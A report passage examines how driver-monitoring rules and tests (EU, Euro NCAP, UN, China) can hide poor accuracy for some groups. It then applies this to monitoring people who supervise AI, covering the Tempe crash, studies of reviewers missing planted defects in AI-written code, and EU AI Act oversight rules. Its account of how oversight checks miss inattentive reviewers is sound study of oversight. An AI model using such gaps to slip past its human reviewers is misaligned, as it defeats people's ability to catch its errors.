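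The two calculations can give very different results:

| Sensitivity in the test | Average | Limit based on differences between people | Limit based on uncertainty of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight people at 55%, two at 0% | 44% | 6% | 32% |
| Eight people at 100%, two at 0% | 80% | 11% | 58% |
| Nineteen people at 70%, one at 0% | 66.5% | 41% | 61% |

The monitor that averages 80% would fail the stricter calculation, which may be unfair. The rule requires only one drowsy episode per participant, and with one episode a person's sensitivity can only be 0% or 100%. The two misses might reflect something about those two people, or they might be bad luck. Several episodes per person would help show which. The rule allows repeated tests but doesn't require them, so a carmaker with one episode per person has a good reason to choose the simple average.

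Even the stricter calculation would pass a monitor that detects 70% of episodes in 19 people and none in the twentieth. If the monitor missed that person's episodes because of a rare eye shape, it could also fail for everyone else with that shape.

### One test driver and a file

The tests for the distraction rule, Regulation 2023/2590, are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023). The monitor has to track the driver's gaze and warn them when they look down for too long, for example at their lap or a low screen. The limit is 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, and 6 seconds at lower speeds from 20 km/h.

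An approved laboratory tests the monitor with at least one driver. By default, the driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair except eyebrows. The driver's eyes must also be within 10 cm forwards or backwards and 5 cm up or down of the position the car's designers assumed. The carmaker may allow a test driver with glasses or a beard, but the laboratory can't require one.

The driver looks at up to 14 places in the car, including each knee, the glove box and the gear shifter, at two speeds. If no warning comes, the laboratory repeats that glance up to twice, and the monitor fails only if it misses all three. The repeats are reasonable because a person may not hold their gaze exactly where the test requires, but they also make the test more lenient. In a car with all 14 places, a monitor that randomly misses 20% of glances would pass about 80% of the time, while one that misses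 half would pass only about 2% of the time. The test is therefore good at catching a monitor that works badly for the driver in the test.

Evidence about other drivers must come from the carmaker's file. The carmaker must run repeated tests with human drivers, report how many took part and who they were, and show that the monitor is effective for "a representative part of the driving population in the Union". This is a clearer demand for variety among test drivers than anything in the drowsiness rule. But the European Commission doesn't specify how many people to test, which traits they should cover or what detection rate counts as effective.

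The requirement also applies only within the limitations the carmaker declares, which can include traits of the driver. If a declared trait makes the monitor work less well for a driver, the warning may come up to 1.5 seconds later. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 46 metres in that time. The rule does not list which traits carmakers may or may not declare, so nothing in its text clearly prevents a carmaker from declaring narrow eyes.

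Even with the extra time, the monitor may not be able to track some drivers well enough to work properly. The carmaker then has to inform them, but it can do so in writing instead of with a warning in the car. The owner's manual that mentions small eye openings is one such notice, but a driver may never read it.

The distraction monitor may switch off while a driver-assistance system controls both speed and steering, provided that this system has its own "appropriate" driver monitoring. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers such systems, requires a prompt after the driver looks away for five seconds, but Deans and colleagues found no specific test procedures in it. The laboratory only checks, under ordinary conditions, that the system behaves as the manufacturer designed it to.

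### The EU tests spread

In March 2026, the UN forum that writes international vehicle rules adopted two new regulations based on the EU tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*, UN Regulation No. 182 builds on the EU drowsiness rule, and all 35 parties present voted for it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025) reports the same vote for UN Regulation No. 183, which builds on the EU distraction rule.

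Countries that apply a UN regulation accept one another's approvals under it, so a carmaker may eventually need only one drowsiness test to sell a model in many markets. That would save money, but weaknesses in Europe's test could then affect drivers elsewhere. A ten-person sample that seems adequate for drivers in one country may not be adequate for drivers in another.

The UN versions may improve. Deans and colleagues expected the first versions to stay close to the EU rules, with changes in later amendments. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 182* lists a paper that Australia submitted in October 2025, before the vote, on opportunities to improve the next version of the drowsiness regulation.

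India had already borrowed the EU drowsiness test. The Automotive Industry Standards Committee's *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning Systems* (2023) keeps the minimum of ten participants, the 40% average and the choice between the two pass conditions. The committee describes this as a learning phase for everyone involved and may raise the standard as they gain experience. It adapted the speed limits to Indian lorries and buses but added no requirement about which Indian drivers to test.

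### Euro NCAP's wider range of drivers

Euro NCAP can't stop a carmaker from selling a car, but it can award fewer points. In Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), driver monitoring is worth 25 of the 30 points for driver engagement. To be eligible, a monitor has to function for all of these drivers:

| Trait | Required range |
|---|---|
| Age | From 16–18 to 80 |
| Sex | Male and female |
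| Height | From a small woman (5th percentile) to a tall man (95th percentile) |
| Skin | Fitzpatrick types 1 to 6, or another suitable scale |
| Eyelid aperture | 6 to 12 mm |

This goes much further than the EU rules. A carmaker that wants the points can't just list narrow eyes or dark skin as a limitation and mention it in the manual. But the protocol sets no minimum detection rate for each group. It defines a "non-functional" system as one that is entirely unavailable, so a monitor that works poorly for narrow eyes might still count as functional.

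The carmaker has to submit a file of evidence at least two months before the tests. The numbers suggested in Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) imply about ten people for testing whether the monitor detects distraction. Two have the darkest skin (Fitzpatrick types 5 and 6), two are over 55 and one has an eyelid aperture of 6 to 8 mm. Nobody is under 18, although the protocol's age range starts at 16.

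The guidance also gives indicative detection rates of 80% for most long glances away from the road, 60% for repeated short glances and phone use, and 40% for drowsiness. Euro NCAP states that neither these rates nor the numbers of people are pass marks. The guidance dates from October 2025, and Euro NCAP left it unchanged when it updated the protocol and the test procedure in July 2026. Its list of current documents, *Safe Driving*, shows the October version alongside the newer documents.

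For distraction, the carmaker averages the detection rate across all the people and all the places they look. If the monitor always detects long glances by eight of the ten people and never by the other two, the average is 80%, exactly the indicative rate. Those two could be the only people with the darkest skin. If the monitor failed only for the one person with narrow eyes, the average would be 90%. The monitor could meet the 60% rate for phone use while failing completely for four of the ten.

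A reviewer who saw such results would have good reason to reject the file, because the protocol requires the monitor to work for everyone in the range. But carmakers report the averages on the guidance's results form, with no separate rate for each person or group, so the reviewer might never see the problem unless the carmaker chose to show it.

Averages can hide false alarms in the same way. The guidance suggests no more than 0.05 false distraction alerts per hour, averaged over many hours of ordinary driving. If ten people each drive for ten hours and the monitor gives five false alerts in total, it meets that rate. All five could go to one driver, who would get a false alert every two hours on average. For this test, the guidance suggests at least one person in each category of height, sex, age, skin and eyelid aperture. Since one person can belong to several categories, three people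 could fill them all.

Euro NCAP's laboratories then check a sample of the claims. *Euro NCAP's Current and Future In-Cabin Monitoring Systems Assessment*, by Palao, Fredriksson and Lenné, explains that when the tests began in 2023, the laboratory randomly picked from its own staff a qualified driver whose traits fell within the required range. A light-skinned man of 35 with wide eyes or a dark-skinned woman of 70 with narrow eyes would qualify, but the laboratory didn't have to test both.

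Euro NCAP's current *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) still requires only that the test driver be within the range. For each check, the driver wears a randomly chosen cap, hat, face mask or pair of dark sunglasses. Euro NCAP also randomly selects at least half of the places where the carmaker claims the monitor can detect a glance. This makes it hard for carmakers to prepare for particular tests, but varying what the driver wears does not replace testing people with different faces.

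The laboratory also drives the car on public roads and notes any false alerts, such as a drowsiness warning when the driver feels wide awake. If the false alerts are a serious problem, Euro NCAP can withhold or withdraw points. Neither EU rule has a comparable check in its pass conditions. The road drive could have caught the faults that Chinese drivers complained about, but only if the laboratory's driver happened to have narrow eyes.

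### When the camera can't see the driver

Euro NCAP requires a driver monitor to work when the driver has clear glasses, a face mask, or a short or long beard. Some things prevent almost any camera from working, so the monitor may stop working, provided it informs the driver, when the cause is dark sunglasses, a hat, a long fringe over the eyes, thick eyelash make-up or a hand at the top of the steering wheel.

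In these cases, the "inform if not functional" rule requires the car to notify the driver within ten seconds by sight, sound or both. Any sound may play only once per journey, but a visual message must stay on or reappear about every ten minutes while the monitor isn't working. This is much better than a line in the manual, because the driver learns about the problem when it occurs.

The rule has a large gap, however, because it applies only when the whole monitor stops working. If the camera loses sight of the eyes but can still follow the head, Euro NCAP calls the system "degraded", and the car doesn't have to tell the driver. The driver may reasonably assume that the monitor can still detect a glance down at a phone, even though it now follows only the head.

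The 2023 version seems to have been stricter. Palao and colleagues describe a requirement to inform the driver if the monitor's performance was degraded. The requirement may have changed because cameras may lose the eyes briefly on many journeys, and drivers might learn to ignore a message that appeared too often. Showing the message only after the camera had lost the eyes for some time could avoid most of this problem.

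The rule also doesn't help drivers whose eyes the camera finds but misreads, because the software still gets a reading and nothing prompts it to report a failure. The laboratory doesn't test for such misreadings. For a camera behind the steering wheel, the driver blocks the view with a hand for at least ten seconds and checks that the car reports the problem. For cameras elsewhere, the laboratory tests only the coverings that the carmaker has said will stop the monitor from working.

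UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for cars that drive themselves on motorways, handles missing signals more safely. According to Deans and colleagues, the car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, have shown otherwise in the last 30 seconds. If it can't confirm that the driver is available, it warns them at once and, if the warning continues for 15 seconds, asks them to take over. A person the camera reads badly may get many unnecessary warnings, but the car won't treat them as available just because it can't see them. However, the regulation sets no performance test, so carmakers don't have to show how often the signs are wrong.

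### China's robot and the unfinished US rule

China's voluntary standard, GB/T 41797-2022, sets a different kind of test for cameras that detect closed eyes, abnormal head posture, yawning, phone use and smoking. According to Deans and colleagues' description of the standard as of 2025, a real driver first performs each behaviour. The monitor must recognise every behaviour at least once and be right at least two-thirds of the time.

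A robot then performs the same behaviours in a parked car while lamps imitate different kinds of sunlight. In this test, the monitor has to reach at least 95%. The standard specifies the robot's dimensions, eyes, mouth, movements and skin material.

A robot can close its eyes in exactly the same way hundreds of times, which no human test driver can do. This makes it easy to compare monitors or check whether a software update has made one worse. The EU drowsiness rule doesn't allow this method because the monitors it covers infer sleepiness from how a person drives, which a machine can't reproduce. The method makes more sense for cameras that look for visible actions.

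But a single robot, like a single crash dummy, represents only some people. A monitor could score 95% on that robot and still misread many people whose eyelids or skin differ from the robot's. Laboratories could reduce this problem by using several robot faces, with eye openings from 6 to 12 mm and skin materials that reflect infrared light as different people's skin does. They would still need human volunteers to check that the robots are realistic.

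The US was further behind in mid-2025. In January 2024, NHTSA asked for public comments on technology to detect impaired drivers, as a first step towards a rule. It was considering alcohol, distraction and drowsiness, and might give priority to alcohol because it causes the most casualties. NHTSA received more than 18,000 comments, and its November 2024 progress report gave no date for a final rule. The agency had also found little data on which combination of sensors would be most accurate. A future US rule could avoid the problems of the EU tests, but American buyers still had no official test of this kind to rely on.

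### Why regulators ask for so little

The European Commission set the drowsiness limits at a level it considered "realistic and attainable", because the technology was immature and sleepiness affects people in different ways. This was a fair argument in 2021. If the limit had been 80% sensitivity, perhaps no car would have passed. A monitor that catches 40% of drowsy episodes is better than none if drivers don't rely on it too much. Higher sensitivity also tends to bring more false alarms, which lead drivers to turn warnings off.

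Immature technology justifies a low threshold, but it doesn't justify applying that threshold only to the average. The Commission could have asked carmakers to reach 40% overall and, say, 25% in each of several groups. The immaturity argument is also weaker now than in 2021, since suppliers reported large improvements by 2025. Yet the UN's new drowsiness regulation still builds on the 2021 test.

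Cost is a stronger objection. To test drowsiness, a carmaker has to keep people up until they are struggling to stay awake, often at night, and a road test needs a safety backup such as a second driver with their own pedals. Ten participants are too few to measure differences between groups, and a large enough sample would cost far more. Distraction is difficult to test because there are so many combinations. Palao and colleagues count 43 combinations of gaze location and movement. Testing each with no covering and with four coverings, on drivers from three age bands, three skin bands and three eyelid bands, would take 5,805 tests per car.

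Palao and colleagues say that Euro NCAP combines the carmaker's file with spot tests because a full test wouldn't fit within its programme. Palao worked for Euro NCAP, and co-author Lenné for Seeing Machines, which makes driver monitors, so both had an interest in a manageable test, but their basic point is hard to dispute. A laboratory could still use three or four drivers chosen for their differences, instead of one, without running all 5,805 tests. Asking carmakers to break down their existing results by group would take even less work.

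Privacy is the third reason for limits on what the monitors may do. Under both EU rules, the monitors must work without identifying the driver and may keep only the data they need, in a "closed-loop system". The distraction rule explicitly allows cameras. These provisions don't prevent a carmaker from measuring volunteers' eyelids or skin tone during a test, so privacy doesn't justify leaving groups out of the approval file.

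But it may make problems harder to find after the car is on sale. Deans and colleagues interpret "closed-loop" to mean that the data can't leave the vehicle. If they are right, a carmaker can't collect alerts from its customers' cars to check whether some drivers get far more than others. It would have to recruit volunteers or wait for complaints, and complaints seldom reveal misses.

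## Which of these problems arise when people supervise AI systems?

A camera can misread the safety operator of a self-driving test car for the same reasons that it can misread any driver. But people who approve or review an AI system's work on a screen can look straight at a mistake without noticing it, so even perfect eye tracking would reveal little about whether they are doing the job. Response times, typing patterns and planted errors may be more useful, but each is likely to give misleading results for some people, such as those who read in a second language or use a screen reader. There seem to be no published comparisons of how accurate these measures are for different groups of reviewers.

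### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed an operator to sit at the wheel and take over if its experimental driving software failed.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and never predicted her path correctly. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but didn't brake hard. Uber had programmed it to wait a second in such cases, partly to avoid braking for false alarms, and not to brake at full force if full braking could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, so avoiding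 the crash depended on the operator.

Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including one continuous stretch of 26.5 seconds. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

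A camera was filming her the whole time, but Uber told investigators that managers usually checked recordings only after someone reported a possible violation. Over about ten months, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the company's phone rules. Nobody had reported this operator, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings. She had never been in trouble at work and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Around the same time, Uber stopped putting a second operator in each car.

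A real-time alarm would have given the operator little time to save the pedestrian. Under the EU's 3.5-second limit for looking down, the alarm for the last glance would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact. The NTSB's figures imply that full braking had to begin about two seconds before impact, which leaves half a second to look up, see the pedestrian and react. A calculation from stopping distance leaves about 1.4 seconds, because the car needed about 21 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at 44 mph.

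The earlier glances offered a much better chance to intervene. The operator looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and the 26.5-second glance happened more than 20 minutes before the crash. If a monitor had reported that glance immediately, a supervisor could have ended the trip.

Uber later brought back the second operator and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. The system also sends a report to a supervisor, who watches the video and decides whether to act. The NTSB recommended that the US vehicle safety regulator check whether companies' test plans include adequate monitoring of operators.

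The crash is an argument for monitoring, but nothing suggests that Uber's original camera had trouble with this operator's face. The new system could fail selectively, though. If it classifies an operator's narrow eyes as a downward glance, her supervisor will get false reports about her. Watching the video should clear her, but a supervisor who receives 20 reports about one operator and none about another may still form a worse impression of the first. If the system fails to detect a distracted operator, human review can't correct the error, because the supervisor never gets a video to watch.

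Commercial fleets use similar arrangements. TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring* notes that monitors added to heavy vehicles often come with a data review to check alerts. TRL found industry standards that define driver-monitoring terms, but none that covers testing and validating the systems in real use.

### Remote operators and control rooms

The NTSB attributes the Tempe operator's behaviour to automation complacency, in which people stop checking a system properly because it rarely fails. Researchers have found complacency in simulated industrial plants and air traffic control, and investigators have found it in aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. It tends to get worse as the automation gets better, because an operator who sees a failure every six months has much less reason to keep watching than one who sees a failure every ten minutes.

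Remote vehicle supervisors and control room operators are in some ways easier to film than drivers, because the light is steady and they sit at roughly the same distance from the camera. But an eye tracker may have to detect which of several neighboring windows on a screen the operator is looking at. Two windows 5 cm apart are separated by only about 4 degrees when viewed from 70 cm away. A drooping eyelid can shift the tracker's estimate by several degrees, so it might record the wrong window all day.

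### Watching people review code

People who supervise AI often read its output or a list of its proposed actions, then approve or reject what they read, rather than watching a road or control panel. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to measure how well people do this kind of review.

In one study, 36 people each worked on six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that measured their heart rate and breathing, while the computer recorded their typing, cursor movements and messages to the agent.

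In one task, the program had to calculate a customer's balance, and the defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

There were 71 usable attempts at tasks with a hidden defect. This is how far the participants got:

| Stage | Attempts |
|---|---|
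| Did some checking beyond the required automatic test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total fixed to 28, or 39%. In 79% of the attempts where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

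In five attempts, participants produced the evidence that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. A gaze monitor could have rated them as perfectly attentive, since the answer was on their screen. Nearly everyone did some extra checking, so counting their activity would have been almost as uninformative.

None of the heart or breathing measures distinguished successful attempts from unsuccessful ones. The gaze data were inconsistent. On average, participants made fewer fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per minute when they fixed the defect than when they missed it, 147 compared with 167. But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another made about seven more fixations per minute on the task they got right.

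This reversal makes it risky to use one threshold for all reviewers. A rule fitted to the overall averages would treat frequent fixations as a bad sign. It would then penalise people who naturally fixate often, and might penalise them most when they were working well. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that universal thresholds may be unsuitable and that future systems should fit a model to each person.

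### Results by group

Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Gender made no significant difference, although with only 23 men and 12 women the study could have missed a moderate one. These results don't show whether the sensors or the typing logs were less accurate for some people than for others.

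As in the eye-tracking research on other subjects, the sample also left out people who would probably have been hard to measure. Participants had to be able to work without prescription glasses because they wore eye-tracking glasses, and the oldest was 35.

Other researchers have tracked the eyes of people who review code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking to study reviews of code labelled as written by a language model. *An Eye for Trust* (2026) studied 37 developers who fixed bugs with help from either a colleague or an AI assistant. It also describes earlier work by Huang and colleagues, who studied gender and bias in code review using medical imaging and eye tracking. They reported differences in how people reviewed. If two groups look at code differently but review it equally well, a rule fitted to one group's gaze could misjudge the other.

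Even good laboratory results might not transfer to the workplace. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on human oversight use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

### Response time

Employers already have one measure of attention, since most software can record how long a reviewer takes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes two warning signs: reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or they don't get longer when the agent's work becomes more complex.

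Both are plausible signs of trouble, but a reviewer can also get faster by learning the job or using better tools. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, and their accuracy didn't change meaningfully. An alarm based on review time alone might have flagged this improvement as a lapse.

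A fixed minimum time also treats fast and slow readers differently. Suppose one reviewer needs 60 seconds to read a document properly and another, who is reading in a second language, needs 120. If the employer flags every approval that takes less than 70 seconds, the fast reader will be flagged even after reading every word, but the slow reader can stop after 75 seconds, with more than a third of the document unread, and not be flagged. If the employer instead sets a maximum time to keep the queue moving, the slow reader is more likely to exceed it by reading the whole document.

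Screen-reader users could fall above or below the review-time threshold. Their software reads the text aloud, and experienced users often listen at several times the speed of normal speech. But a badly labelled table or an unlabelled chart can take them much longer than it takes a sighted colleague, and that delay reflects the document's accessibility more than the reviewer's attention.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the time spent on a task seemed to be one of the best signs of good reviewing. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. However, someone who finds a defect then has to fix it, so some of the extra time may be a result of finding the defect rather than a cause. A monitor that has to warn a reviewer before they approve something couldn't use that part of the difference.

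### Typing and cursor movements

Participants who fixed a hidden defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They may have been reading, thinking, or waiting for the agent to make the correction. The amount of typing and cursor movement didn't distinguish the two groups.

Pauses in typing can have causes other than careful work, though an employer might reasonably treat them as a sign of it. Someone who dictates may hardly touch the keyboard, so a simple monitor would always rate them as thoughtful. A reviewer with a tremor may leave longer gaps between keystrokes because typing is difficult, and may also move the cursor back and forth before hitting a button. Other monitors might count that movement as active inspection or as restlessness. People who navigate only by keyboard produce no cursor movement.

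Approval records don't depend on these physical differences. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero isn't really reviewing. This is true in the long run, but over a short record even a careful operator may have had nothing to override. If the machine makes a mistake in 1% of cases, there is a 37% chance that 100 cases in a row contain no mistake (0.99^100). An employer would need about 300 cases for that chance to fall to 5%.

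### Planted errors

Airports test baggage screeners with software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. The software records whether the screener reports it and, if so, reveals that it was a test. An employer could test the people who review AI outputs in the same way, by adding some outputs that contain a known mistake. The system would have to block the planted action even if the reviewer approved it, or the test could cause an accident.

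Unlike gaze and timing, planted errors measure whether the reviewer catches mistakes, which is the reason for having a reviewer. They also don't require a camera. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends tracking the share of planted errors each reviewer catches, both in normal work and in periodic tests without the machine's help.

Comparing those two figures could help explain a poor result. A reviewer who catches 80% of planted errors in the periodic test but 50% in normal work probably has the necessary skill but isn't applying it, perhaps because of fatigue or too much trust in the AI system. One who catches 50% in both may need training, or may be unable to perceive some of the errors. A blind reviewer can't detect a mistake in an image if their software receives no description of the image. Someone reading in a second language may miss a subtle change of tone, even if they are excellent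 at spotting wrong numbers.

The score also depends heavily on which errors are chosen. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 8% of participants fixed the hidden defect in the hardest task and 75% did in the easiest, so a team that happened to get more of the hard tasks would look careless.

Planted errors also can't show whether someone is paying attention at a given moment. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 items a day and one in 100 is a test. After 20 working days they have seen 40 tests. If they caught 32 of them, their true detection rate is probably between 65% and 90%. That is enough to notice a serious problem over a month, but two tests a day are too few to show that the reviewer is falling asleep on a particular afternoon.

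The tests might also change the behaviour they measure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct result came in between. The 11 cases involved only six people, so the difference is only suggestive. If it is real, ending a test by telling people that the error was planted could make them more careful for the next item or two. This would be good for safety, but it would make results from frequent tests a poor guide to how people perform without them.

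### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard, override or reverse its output. The article doesn't require anyone to measure whether the people overseeing a system are paying attention.

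A company could therefore document its controls thoroughly and learn little about the people who use them. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for automating checks against the Act, looks for missing oversight measures, interfaces and ways to intervene. Such a check can establish that an override button exists, but not that a tired reviewer would press it. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts such checklists with trials in which overseers watch a system for a set period and testers record whether they notice and correct its errors. Trials would produce better evidence, and testers could run them by planting errors for overseers to find.

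Article 10 requires the data behind a high-risk system to be sufficiently representative and to have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. For hiring software, those people are the applicants. The employee who reviews the software's rankings is covered only if the tool that monitors the employee is itself a high-risk AI system. It often would be, because the Act's high-risk list includes AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The tool's supplier would then need data from a suitable range of reviewers. But a plain timer that flags fast approvals may not count as AI, so the Act might not protect the slow readers and screen-reader users for whom the timer gives wrong results.

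The Act also bans AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble defines emotions to include happiness, anger and embarrassment, but not physical states such as pain or fatigue. It also mentions systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. A fatigue monitor for a safety operator is therefore allowed in principle. Attention is harder to classify. Software that records where a reviewer is looking infers no emotion, but software that uses the reviewer's face to label them "bored" or "frustrated" might be inferring one, in which case its maker would have to rely on the safety exception.

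The ban has applied since February 2025, but the high-risk rules have not started because an amendment postponed them. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's high-risk list, which include employment. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, they start on 2 August 2028. Cars fall mostly outside these requirements because type approval covers them.

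The same amendment may make selective failures easier to find. To learn whether a monitor works worse for disabled people or a particular ethnic group, a supplier needs sensitive data about the people in its tests. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

### Where the comparison with oximeters breaks down

As with patients, a monitor that is accurate on average can still be inaccurate for a small group of reviewers, such as those who use screen readers. Relying on a proxy is also risky in both cases. An oximeter at least measures light that has passed through the patient's blood, whereas the time a reviewer spends on a page is much more loosely related to what the reviewer understood.

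The main difference is that researchers can check an oximeter against a blood sample, but they have no comparable test of whether a reviewer was thinking. A planted error comes closest, but it shows only whether the reviewer caught that error, and people can catch a mistake by luck or miss it after careful thought. To compare a gaze monitor's accuracy across groups of reviewers, researchers would first have to choose a standard to measure it against, and a biased standard could create an apparent gap between groups or hide a real one.

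Driver monitoring is in between. A driver who is looking at a phone almost certainly can't see a pedestrian in the road, so a correct reading of the eyes is good evidence of danger. But a reviewer who looks out of the window may be working out why a result seems wrong, and a blind reviewer may never look at the screen.

Reviewers can also adapt to the measurement, which patients can't do with an oximeter. If the software flags approvals made in under 70 seconds, reviewers will soon learn to wait that long, and they may scroll up and down to look busy. A measure that predicted good reviewing in an experiment, where nobody's job depended on it, could become useless once managers started using it.

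### Is this surveillance?

Many employees would reasonably regard a camera that tracks their eyes all day as surveillance. The data can reveal things an employer has no need to know. A typing log that shows a tremor may expose an illness, and a gaze record may expose an eye condition. If the monitor misreads people with these conditions, they also have to choose between disclosing the condition and accepting a bad score.

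Another objection is that monitoring overseers misplaces the blame, and that a company should redesign the job instead of filming the person who struggles to do it. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that the Tempe operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. But the NTSB also found that Uber had failed to manage the predictable effects of dull supervisory work, and it concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

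Attention may not be enough, because even attentive reviewers can anchor on an algorithm's output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people received an algorithm's score to help them make decisions. Their decisions became no more accurate, and in some conditions the racial disparity in them grew, because people anchored on the score. The book recommends that reviewers make their own judgement before they see the machine's, that employers keep the workload manageable, and that someone audit a sample of the approvals for rubber-stamping.

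These are good reasons to fix the job first, but an employer still needs to check whether the changes worked. Planted errors and audits can show this, and they are much less intrusive than a camera. For most people who review AI outputs at a desk, the case for tracking their eyes or heart rate is weak, because the best available experiment found that neither measure reliably predicted success.

The case is much stronger in a test car, because looking away is itself dangerous, an alarm can help within seconds, and the people at risk include pedestrians who never agreed to take part in the test.

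## What should designers do for people the instrument reads badly?

A personal baseline is probably the best remedy for a driver with narrow eyes, because the monitor then compares the driver's eye opening with what is normal for that driver. It doesn't help a driver whose eyes the camera can't find, who needs another way to show that they are paying attention. More varied training data and extra sensors help with some failures, but both are expensive. The right choice also depends on how a wrong reading affects the person.

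### What each error does

When a monitor misses a lapse, an inattentive person stays in charge, and trust in the monitor can make that person less attentive. Suppose a driver is inattentive 5% of the time without a monitor and 8% with one, because they relax. If the monitor catches 80% of the lapses, undetected inattention falls to 1.6%. If it catches only 30%, undetected inattention rises to 5.6%, and this driver would be safer without it.

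False alarms could also make a monitor worse than having no monitor. Grzelak and Brandao suggest that needless sounds or vibrations could stress or annoy an alert driver, who might then drive worse, though they didn't test this.

Drivers tolerate many alerts. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) surveyed 3,475 US owners of cars with an infrared camera that monitors drivers for distraction and drowsiness. Among those who used the system, 97% had received a distraction alert in the previous 30 days, and 28% had received ten or more. Even so, 87% of owners drove with it on most or all of the time, and 70% wanted it in their next car.

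The drowsiness alerts seemed less accurate. Of the 1,163 drivers who had received one, 81% said they had been warned at least once when they weren't drowsy, and only 12% said they had ever been warned when about to fall asleep. People are poor judges of their own sleepiness, so some of the alerts that drivers thought were false may have been correct. Some complaints about distraction alerts were mistaken, since many drivers who said they weren't distracted had been adjusting the radio, navigation or heating.

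In a survey of Subaru owners, only 4% of those with a driver profile had switched the monitor off in its settings. Of the 133 who explained why, 41% said it gave too many alerts, 40% found it annoying and 9% said it didn't work well with glasses. If a monitor gives one group many more false alarms, more drivers in that group will probably switch it off. The survey can't show whether this happens, because it didn't report results by ethnicity or eye shape. Its respondents were also unusual, since 69% were over 60 and only 1.7% of the owners Subaru invited completed the survey.

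Drivers seem less patient with safety systems in general. More than half of the UK drivers surveyed for a 2025 report by the consumer group Which? switched such systems off, according to CarExpert's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems*. The University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives* lists false alarms and constant beeping among the reasons drivers do this. Drivers tend to forgive an unnecessary alarm if they can see what set it off, but a driver with narrow eyes who gets a drowsiness warning on an empty road at noon can't see any cause.

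Mitsubishi responded to the problem in 2024 by making the driver monitor in its Triton pickup less sensitive. That should reduce false alarms, but it probably also increases misses, including among drivers who had no false alarms before.

At work, a wrong reading can cost money. Grzelak and Brandao warn that insurers could raise premiums for people whom a detector wrongly rates as sleepy, or refuse to pay for an accident. Employers could rank drivers by drowsiness and dismiss those rated sleepiest. US trucking managers already use tracking data to dispute drivers' claims that they are tired, and a monitor that reports an exhausted driver as alert would give a manager another reason to refuse a break. These harms are predictions based on how companies use other data, not documented cases involving drowsiness detectors.

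### Broader training data

A network trained on many kinds of faces can learn to tell signs of sleepiness from ordinary differences between people. The best evidence for this is a drowsiness detector that became much more accurate after training on artificial faces similar to the ones it had misread.

Artificial faces have their own flaws. Ngxande and colleagues found it easier to make open eyes look closed in a picture than to make closed eyes look open, and the eyes they opened came out blurry. A detector trained on such pictures could learn to treat blur as a sign that someone is awake. Their detector did well on separate test images, so it can't have relied on blur alone, but a developer should check for such shortcuts.

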